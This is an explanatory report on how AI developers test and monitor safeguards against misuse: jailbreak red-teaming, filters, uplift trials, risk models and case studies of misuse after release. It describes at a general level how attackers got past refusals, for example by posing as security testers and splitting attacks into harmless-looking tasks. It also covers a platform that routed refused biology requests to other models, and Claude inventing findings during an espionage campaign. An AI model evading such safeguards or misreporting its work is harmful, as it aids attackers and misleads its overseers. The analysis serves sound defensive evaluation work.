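Account monitoring looks for patterns in what a user does over time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends a user who keeps making suspicious requests, then warns and finally bans them. Its staff report the worst cases to the police, and identity checks make it harder for a banned user to open another account.

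A developer can also restrict who gets a model. Anthropic offers its newest model in two forms, as Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and blocks high-risk requests about biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model without those blocks, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. In November 2026, OpenAI also gave a small group of vetted customers a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

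An open-weight model, which anyone can download, loses nearly all of this protection. Whoever runs it can switch off the filters and cheaply remove the trained refusals, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies that people have already downloaded.

### What a developer should show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published recommendations for judging these layers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) set out five steps:

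1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers the developer has in mind.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep attackers away from the system, and others keep the rest effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, ideally with outsiders collecting or checking it.
4. Plan to repeat the tests, because people will invent new jailbreaks.
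5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and explain why to outside reviewers.

The developer sets the requirement before testing so that it can't lower the bar later, as with the margin in a drug-liking trial. But because the developer chooses the requirement, it can make the test easy by promising to stop only casual users.

### Fixed sets of harmful requests

In the simplest test, the developer sends each new model the same list of harmful requests. Testers count how many the model refuses, or calculate the share of attacks that succeed, called the attack success rate. These tests are cheap to run, and because the list stays the same, developers can compare versions of a model.

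Developers describe a model's tests and risks in a document called a system card. A single average score can hide differences between topics and between types of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model responded harmlessly to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists fixed jailbreaks and multi-turn ones under different headings.

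It also matters which layers are switched on. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. OpenAI supplied several versions of the same model with different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how they responded to a set of requests about evading screening:

| Version | Response |
|---|---|
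| Early version, biological filters off | Rarely refused |
| Updated version, biological filters off | Refused every request |
| Versions with full production safeguards | Refused every request |

A tester who saw only the production versions would have reported a perfect score and missed that the model's trained refusals barely worked. The model would have refused little to anyone who got past the filters. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions a week later, so the outside test led to a repair before the model's public release.

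The perfect score after the repair is less informative than the failure before it, because OpenAI knew by then what kind of request SecureBio was using. A model can learn to refuse one kind of request without refusing similar ones, and a new set of requests would test whether that happened. OpenAI wrote in its system card that it adjusted the model's refusals after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance", according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the card.

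A low attack success rate can also give false comfort. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) gives a rate of 0.7% for Argon on a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. That differs from misuse, because the user may be the victim, but the arithmetic is the same. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

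1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.7% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. The true figure could be higher because attackers learn from their failures, or lower because repeating an attack that can't work doesn't help. But for someone who can keep trying, the best attack matters much more than the average one.

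### Expert red teaming

Unlike a fixed list of test prompts, red-teamers can change their approach when the safeguards block them. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and testers often record how long it takes to find one.

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but the effort needed to find one has risen sharply for some systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the later system's, about 40 times as long.

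The two times measure somewhat different work. The 10 minutes covered finding and applying an already public weakness, while the seven hours covered inventing a new attack. If the inventor published it, the next person might need only minutes. A time-to-jailbreak figure measures how long the first person takes, and timing stops at the first general success, much as FDA lets a laboratory stop once it has defeated a tablet.

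Protection is also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them. A headline figure of "seven hours" therefore applies to one company's model and one kind of harm.

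These are the hours experts needed, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer. It also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

Anthropic's second generation of filters has produced the most impressive red-teaming result. The original filter on answers examined each answer alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a replacement that evaluates the answer in the context of the whole conversation. A filter that needs little computing power screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system also uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead of its words. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight harmful questions. No single attack produced answers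 to all eight that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

If successes arrived at random at a steady rate, 1,700 hours without one would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about one per 570 hours (3 ÷ 1,700). That would be far better than seven hours, but the calculation overstates the filters' strength for two reasons. An attack that worked on seven of the eight questions would count as a failure, even though it might be enough for a real attacker. And 1,700 hours spread across many people, some of whom may give up early, is a weaker test than 1,700 hours from a few skilled people who build on what they learn.

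System cards often give a verdict without such detail. Anthropic says in its executive summaries for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 that it found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, but how reassuring that is depends on how well it searched. Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that, according to Google's model card for Argon, red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". He complained that he often couldn't tell what a score meant in Google's separate 217-page safety report.

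After a jailbreak is found, someone also has to check the fix. AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. SecureBio did get to retest GPT-6.2 Astra on the task the model had failed.

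### Bounties and public contests

A developer can offer a bounty to anyone who reports a working jailbreak. The bounty reaches people no company would think to hire, and the developer pays nothing for failed attempts. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers also buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice attacker might spend.

A bounty tests whether anyone can defeat the safeguards and is willing to sell the method at the price offered. If nobody claims a $20,000 bounty, finding a successful attack may cost more than that. The people who could find one may also not have heard of the offer, dislike its terms, or prefer to keep the method to themselves.

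Public contests collect attacks in a similar way. AISI and the company Gray Swan AI ran one on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. AISI measured how often a selection of the attacks worked on different models and compared the results with the models' scores on a science exam. The R² was 0.097, so differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. The contest covered many kinds of malicious request, and the result might differ for biological weapons alone.

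Outside researchers who find a jailbreak also need somewhere to report it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls for better reporting channels and cites research that used simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. When a model has that many, paying for one jailbreak and fixing it would barely lower an attacker's chances of success.

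### Automated attacks and the price of a jailbreak

Developers and institutes also use software that adjusts each attack according to how the safeguards responded to the last one. They can measure how often it succeeds for a given number of attempts or amount of computing. Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt. In February 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

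Software can keep attacking a model for as long as testers want, and they can repeat the same attacks on every new version. But a program tries only the kinds of attack that its designers built into it, so a model that withstands them may still be vulnerable to a person with a different idea. The program may also make so many suspicious requests that a real developer would have banned the account long before an attack succeeded. Unless the test includes bans, it will make the complete system look weaker than it is.

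Because human time and computing time are hard to compare, some testers convert both into money. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold under identical test conditions. For Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000.

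That is a strong result relative to the other models, but $14,000 is only a lower bound on the cost. Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so some novices could afford to search for longer than FAR.AI did.

### Wrongful refusals

A model that refused everything would pass every test described so far. Developers therefore also count wrongful refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request.

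Perez and Sharma report that their new filters refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary use, or one in 2,000. That rate is negligible for most users, but the refusals presumably fall mainly on people whose work is close to the forbidden topics. In an extreme hypothetical case, if one request in 1,000 came from a biologist and all the refusals fell on biologists, the filters would refuse half of biologists' requests. Developers should therefore also report the refusal rate for the professions most affected.

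Wrongful refusals can come from either the model or the filters. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 itself rarely refused harmless requests. The company was still trying to reduce false positives from the cyber filters, and in the meantime had chosen a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks". A wider margin means blocking some material close to the forbidden topic, so that a disguised request has to look much more innocent to get through. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it would continue to block some benign and borderline uses.

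Companies have good reason to err on the side of blocking too much. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added filters that block more cybersecurity tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

Improvements in safeguards are easy to misreport. Mediasat reported that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, while Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reported about 55% fewer *unneeded* blocks. If Mint is right, the filters became more accurate. A fall in all blocks could also mean that Anthropic had relaxed the filters and was letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic has also made mistaken blocks less disruptive by having an earlier Opus model answer the requests that Fable 5.2 blocks.

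### Human uplift trials

None of these tests measures whether harmful answers would help anyone do harm. Researchers measure that with uplift trials, in which they give some people an AI system and others only the ordinary alternatives, then compare how well the two groups do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do practical laboratory work using either AI models or the internet alone. They registered the trial in advance, fixed their statistical plan before learning who was in which group, and had independent judges assess the results. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

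The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish the sequence, but very few people in either group finished. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. Roughly calculated, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by almost four fifths to nearly tripling it.

The trial also measured the help people got from mid-2025 models, and developers have since released much more capable ones. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Although this is a company's assessment rather than a trial result, it is a good reason not to apply the 2025 finding to newer models.

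The study by Hong and colleagues also did not test safeguards. It compared AI with the internet, but testing safeguards requires comparing a protected model with an unprotected one. A trial with three groups could make both comparisons. Even then, the volunteers would only be stand-ins for real misusers, as they were in the drug-liking trials.

AISI got a very different result on a written task. It asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have.

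Both results can be right, because an AI system can supply written knowledge immediately, but a novice still has to learn to work with their hands and notice when an experiment is going wrong. AISI also says that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or the most motivated people may have used it most.

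### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A developer still has to decide whether, say, seven hours is enough. It can justify the decision with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two forms. A developer can argue that the model is not capable of giving dangerous help, or that safeguards prevent people from getting that help.

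Clymer and colleagues work through an example for a model that could give dangerous help. Their hypothetical attacker is a novice who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help such a person would need.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model) and records how many requests each red-teamer has fulfilled as time passes.
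3. The developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them but lets them continue, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate team works out how long a banned person would need to get back in.
4. The developer combines the results into a curve, E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests.
5. Experts estimate how many people make an attempt each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success would do, and how likely success is after a given time, both without AI and with an unprotected model.
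6. The developer uses E(r) to work out how much the safeguards slow an attacker down, and recalculates the risk.

Call the chance of success after time t p_pre(t) with the unprotected model and p_post(t) with the protected one. If a person makes Q requests per week, r requests take r/Q weeks without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) weeks with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the same requests bring the person equally close to success either way:

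p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The annual risk is then:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, and f(t) describes how long people try before giving up. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model, subtracts the risk with no AI, and compares the difference with a limit set beforehand.

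As an invented example, suppose that a person makes 10 requests a week and that evading the safeguards adds a fifth of a week to each request. Each request then takes three times as long, so the person gets only as far in 12 weeks as they would have in four without the safeguards.

| Weeks before giving up | Attempts per year | Chance of success without AI | With unprotected AI | With protected AI |
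|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 | 15 | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 36 | 5 | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.35 |

The unprotected model adds 1.80 successes a year and the protected model adds 0.25, so the safeguards remove 86% of the uplift. Most of their effect is on the 80 people who give up after a month. More than half of the remaining successes come from the five most persistent people.

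This result depends heavily on the shape of E(r). In the example, each request takes the attacker extra time. A universal jailbreak is different because the attacker only has to find it once and can then use it on every request. If finding one takes a week, someone who persists for 36 weeks still has 35 weeks of unrestricted help, and the safeguards achieve almost nothing. On this model, seven hours of expert work would be a trivial barrier to a project lasting months, unless a novice needs far longer or the jailbreak soon stops working. The developer in the example retrains its filters every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has found, so that the attacker has to keep finding new ones.

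Clymer and colleagues also consider what happens if a universal jailbreak appears after release and the developer can't repair it. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because attempts to cause harm are slow and people who have already started need time to benefit from the jailbreak. The developer has promised to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it acts in time. A one-month response would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days with a handful of answers, and Clymer and colleagues don't solve that problem.

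They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and some of its assumptions could understate the risk. They hold the number of attempts constant even when a jailbreak becomes public, though easy access might lead more people to try. They also assume that attackers make the same requests as they would to an unprotected model. A sensible attacker would use the AI only for the parts they couldn't find elsewhere, so they would have fewer requests to get past the safeguards.

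The developer can measure E(r) by paying for more red teaming. It has no comparable way to measure how many people will attempt such a crime or how much damage they would do. These two numbers multiply the risk equally with and without safeguards, so they don't affect the 86% in the example, but they determine whether the remaining risk is below the limit.

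## What is known about AI misuse after release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google monitor their models for misuse after release and now publish regular reports on what they find. These reports supply most of the public evidence on AI misuse, but the companies choose which cases to include.

### Where the evidence comes from

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, ranging from espionage to dating fraud. Anthropic describes them as the most notable and novel activity it found and warns that they "aren't typical misuse," so they are poor evidence of what most misusers do, though they are good evidence of what some can do.

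The companies also publish a few counts. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators found them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

A filter's alert can start an investigation, but a filter only flags what its designers built it to detect. In one of Anthropic's cases, a customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge is useful to someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous.

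Security firms see an attack from the victim's side. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity Google sees on its Gemini models and on the work of Mandiant, its team that investigates break-ins. In May 2026 Google announced that it had, for the first time, identified an attacker with a "zero-day" exploit (one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes was developed with AI. Google said it may have stopped a large attack. Investigators who start from malicious code have to infer how its author wrote it, while an AI developer can read the prompts but often can't see what happened next.

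Sometimes another organization also reports on an operation that an AI developer has found. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that compromised hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach people connected with Ukraine, and Microsoft published a report on the same method in July 2026. The FBI has warned the public about a scam run by fake law firms, whose accounts OpenAI had banned. Such a match confirms that an operation existed, but not that AI made it worse.

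Public incident databases add limited evidence beyond what AI companies disclose, because they rely heavily on news stories, many of which repeat those disclosures. A case can therefore appear in several places and still rest on one company's account.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

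The operators got past the model's trained refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Their software also split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless alone. Their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It later improved its cyber filters. It did not report whether the group came back.

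Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, which it inferred from the speed and volume of requests. These are reasonable evidence that people weren't typing each instruction, but the estimate doesn't account for how difficult each task was. People still chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and decided which data to take. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that didn't work, so some of its work was useless to the attackers.

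Much of the account is hard for others to check because Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces, such as server addresses, that other investigators could compare with their own records. (It did publish such traces for several cases in its September 2026 report.) Anthropic could also see only the group's use of Claude. Nobody outside the group can say whether it also used other models, or how many of the intrusions it would have managed without AI, so the uplift is unknown even if the whole account is correct.

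### The virology platform

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's biological filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Vaccine researchers do similar work, but this project was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated further even though the filter had blocked every exchange.

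The investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that kept no record of what customers wrote. Its developers knew the filters annoyed their customers and had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

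Anthropic banned the accounts, helped to take down the relay networks, and told the other AI companies and the authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform again through subscriptions under new identities, and it changed the service to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models from the start. Before deployment, the developers ran a test that failed if any such request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, after the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

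The filter was a success only in the narrow sense that Claude gave few harmful answers, and the research continued. Claude even helped edit some of the project's later writing, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function.

Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions, and it does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It infers from the later documents that the work had gone beyond a proposal. Outsiders can't check that inference or the quality of the other models' answers.

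### A refusal and a return

In October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement and concludes that the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

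OpenAI could check part of this. The status report included a hashtag, which investigators found on several sites from late October, next to cartoons that matched the plan. The videos they found had at most four views each, and the most popular cartoon on one art site had 108. The user said the social networks had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

This may not have been a move to another AI system, because people ran such campaigns long before chatbots existed and the planners may have written the plan themselves. But one account posted five cartoons, four of them labelled as AI-generated, and OpenAI doesn't think its models made them. Somebody probably used another company's tool for the pictures, though they may have been using it anyway.

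### What the counts leave out

The figure of 832 banned accounts does not show how common misuse is, because it depends on both how many accounts misuse the model and what share of them the company catches. If 4,000 accounts misuse a model and the company catches 20%, it bans 800. If it catches 40% the next year, it bans 1,600, even though misuse has not increased. (These figures are invented, because no company publishes the real ones.) A change in the number of bans can therefore reflect a change in misuse, in detection, or in how well misusers hide.

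Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. The orthopoxvirus application came through a single account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers, while Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot AI relayed requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Other misusers have no account. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, and the activity appeared under the names of the keys' real owners.

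The companies also count different things: OpenAI counts networks, while Anthropic counts accounts. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers, though the rival may not intend any harm. The reason for a ban can be misleading too. Anthropic banned two accounts working on toxins because their users were in countries it doesn't serve, and its filters had let most of the work through by design. The definition of "uplift" also varies. In its threat reports, Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, a looser measure than the change in a person's chance of success.

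When a scheme uses models from several providers, no single provider sees all of it. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude wrote the personas' messages, while one outside model suggested replies for paid human workers and another made the profile pictures. Within any one conversation, the instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies, which is about the only way to piece together such a case.

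A better estimate would come from trained reviewers judging a random sample of conversations. This would show what share of conversations involve misuse, and repeating it would show whether that share is changing. The closest thing Anthropic describes is a sweep of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. The sweep covered a fixed period and a defined group, but that group is far from typical of Claude's users. Random sampling would still miss customers whose conversations the provider doesn't keep, and reviewers would often struggle to tell a vaccine project from a weapon project.

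Apart from a single distillation case, none of the misuse described in the report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Their safeguards may have deterred people, but there was also less opportunity for misuse, because Fable was new and access to both models had been limited.

### Do misusers move to open-weight models?

An open-weight model is the obvious alternative for a blocked user, because nobody can ban them from a copy on their own computer. Open-weight models used to be much worse than closed ones, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

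How far open-weight models lag depends on the skill. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure, from 16 October, of six to seven months in cyber, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model.

A short lag between the best closed and open models shows that misusers could soon switch to open models, but it isn't evidence that they do. Many misusers don't need the best model, and someone who wants fluent scam messages could have switched long ago. Someone who needs an ability that only the newest closed model has must wait for an open model to catch up, so the closed model's safeguards still matter for that person during the lag. Cost and convenience also affect whether people switch. A large open model needs expensive hardware or a company willing to host it, while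 criminals can buy stolen access to a closed one.

Several cases suggest that misusers will go to a lot of trouble to keep using closed models. The virology platform's operator returned to Claude within days of the bans. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, without success. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two operations, both probably Chinese, that disguised their location to use ChatGPT. OpenAI says it can't tell why they didn't use the capable Chinese models available to them.

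But a closed provider would see these cases whether or not most people leave. Someone who gives up on ChatGPT and downloads a model stops appearing in OpenAI's records, just like someone who gives up altogether. The virology platform's fallback became known only because its developers kept using Claude to write the code, and the Japanese campaign only because its planner came back for help with a report.

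There is decent evidence that some people who misuse AI use open-weight models. The user behind the Takaichi request claimed that teams in one Chinese province had experimented with locally run models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports malware that calls an AI model while it runs, and The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* names the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder among the models involved. None of this shows that safeguards drove anyone to open-weight models, since the malware's programmers may have picked one because it was free.

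Using several AI systems at once also seems to be common, which makes it harder to tell whether someone has moved from one system to another. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the actors it disrupted increasingly appeared to use more than one AI model. One operation, probably Russian, had returned after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video tools.

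The clearest evidence of refused requests moving to other AI systems is still the virology platform, whose developers deliberately rerouted them. Anthropic describes the destination first as a competitor's model and later as more permissive models, but doesn't say whether their weights were open. The case therefore shows that the developers substituted one AI system for another, but not that they used an open-weight model.

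People blocked from one model can also switch to another from the same company. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says its filters forced the researcher to use these models, but it gives no details of failed attempts on the stronger ones, and price or habit could also explain the choice. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. If so, this kind of switch lowers the harm, because the substitute is weaker than the protected product (r is below 1 in the net-harm rule), whereas heroin was more dangerous than OxyContin.

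That advantage shrinks as the substitutes improve, and the protected models may be contributing to that improvement. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and using such material to train its Qwen models, some of which are open-weight. Claude's safeguards don't pass to a model trained in this way. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so an independent check of the accusation would be useful.

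Companies that share information about banned users can track some of them from one hosted model to another, but not to a model running on a private computer. Finding people who make that switch would require evidence from seized computers, interviews with offenders, or forums where they discuss their tools.

### What the law makes companies report

Nearly all the cases above are public because a company decided to publish them. The laws that now require reporting mostly concern serious harm, and a jailbreak by itself doesn't usually qualify.

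The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models promise to keep monitoring them after release and to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or property, or major disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days for infrastructure disruption to 15 days for harm to health. The monitoring promise is broader, because a company has to consider evidence that its safeguards have stopped working in order to keep its risk assessment current, but it doesn't have to make that evidence public.

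California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. It also covers injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It does not cover cases in which someone gets past a model's filters and obtains dangerous instructions but hurts nobody.

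New York nearly adopted a wider reporting rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report a critical failure of technical or administrative controls if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and takes effect in January 2027.

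Such rules can miss important evidence. The virology platform case is the best public evidence of what people do when a safeguard stops them, but it would probably not have counted as a serious incident in Europe or a critical one in California, because Anthropic reported no injury and its filter worked as intended.

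## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not

No published work appears to compare abuse-deterrent opioids with AI safeguards. The closest is Clymer and colleagues' risk model, which they built only for AI. The lessons below therefore rest on analogy. The opioid record can help identify what to check, but it can't prove that AI safeguards will fail in the same way.

AI has had one episode that resembles a drug recall. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

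### Test every route and weight it by harm

Endo made Opana ER harder to snort, and many users began injecting it. An AI developer should therefore test every way people might get harmful help, and give the most weight to those that could do the most damage.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes jailbreaks that work in a single exchange from those that work in a long conversation or while an AI agent carries out a long task. It reports that the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the method to agent tasks within days. A developer that tested only single exchanges would not have known that the method also worked on agent tasks, where a model can do much more for an attacker.

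One can object that FDA had five routes of abuse to consider, while nobody can list all the ways to misuse a general-purpose model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares red teaming to the stress tests banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests didn't include a bad enough fall in house prices, because people tend to test what they already imagined. Any weights for harm would also be partly guesswork.

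That is a good reason not to treat a completed list as proof of safety. But leaving out the weights doesn't avoid the guesswork, since a plain average counts a mildly rude answer the same as a plan to sabotage a power station. Rough weights are possible. Anthropic, for example, sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging, and sets its filters accordingly. Those filters don't cover fraud and scams, so a good result from testing them is no evidence about fraud.

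### Report the effort at which a safeguard first fails

FDA asks laboratories how much effort it took to defeat a tablet's abuse-deterrent properties, while AI developers more often report how much effort testers spent without defeating a model's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It did not say how long they took to find the narrower jailbreaks.

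However, estimates of the effort needed to break a safeguard go out of date. Anthropic's 1,700 hours of red teaming came before the UK AI Security Institute announced its automated attack in February 2026, so attackers might now break the same filters much sooner. Attackers could also use published estimates to choose which model to try first.

Developers can deal with the first problem by dating each figure, stating who did the work and with what tools, and measuring again when a new kind of attack appears. The second problem seems minor, because attackers can find the weakest model by trying several. Developers can publish how much effort an attack takes without publishing the method, as FDA showed when it replaced the details of its Opana ER tests with codes.

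The figure should also separate two kinds of skill. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity scores skill in cyberattacks separately from skill in manipulating a model. A competent hacker may be bad at writing jailbreaks, and the total hours don't show which skill was scarce.

### Compare with what misusers would otherwise use

An abuse-deterrent tablet has to perform better than a comparator. A jailbreak should be compared with the other tools an attacker could use.

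The main dispute over Fable 5 was whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. The Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

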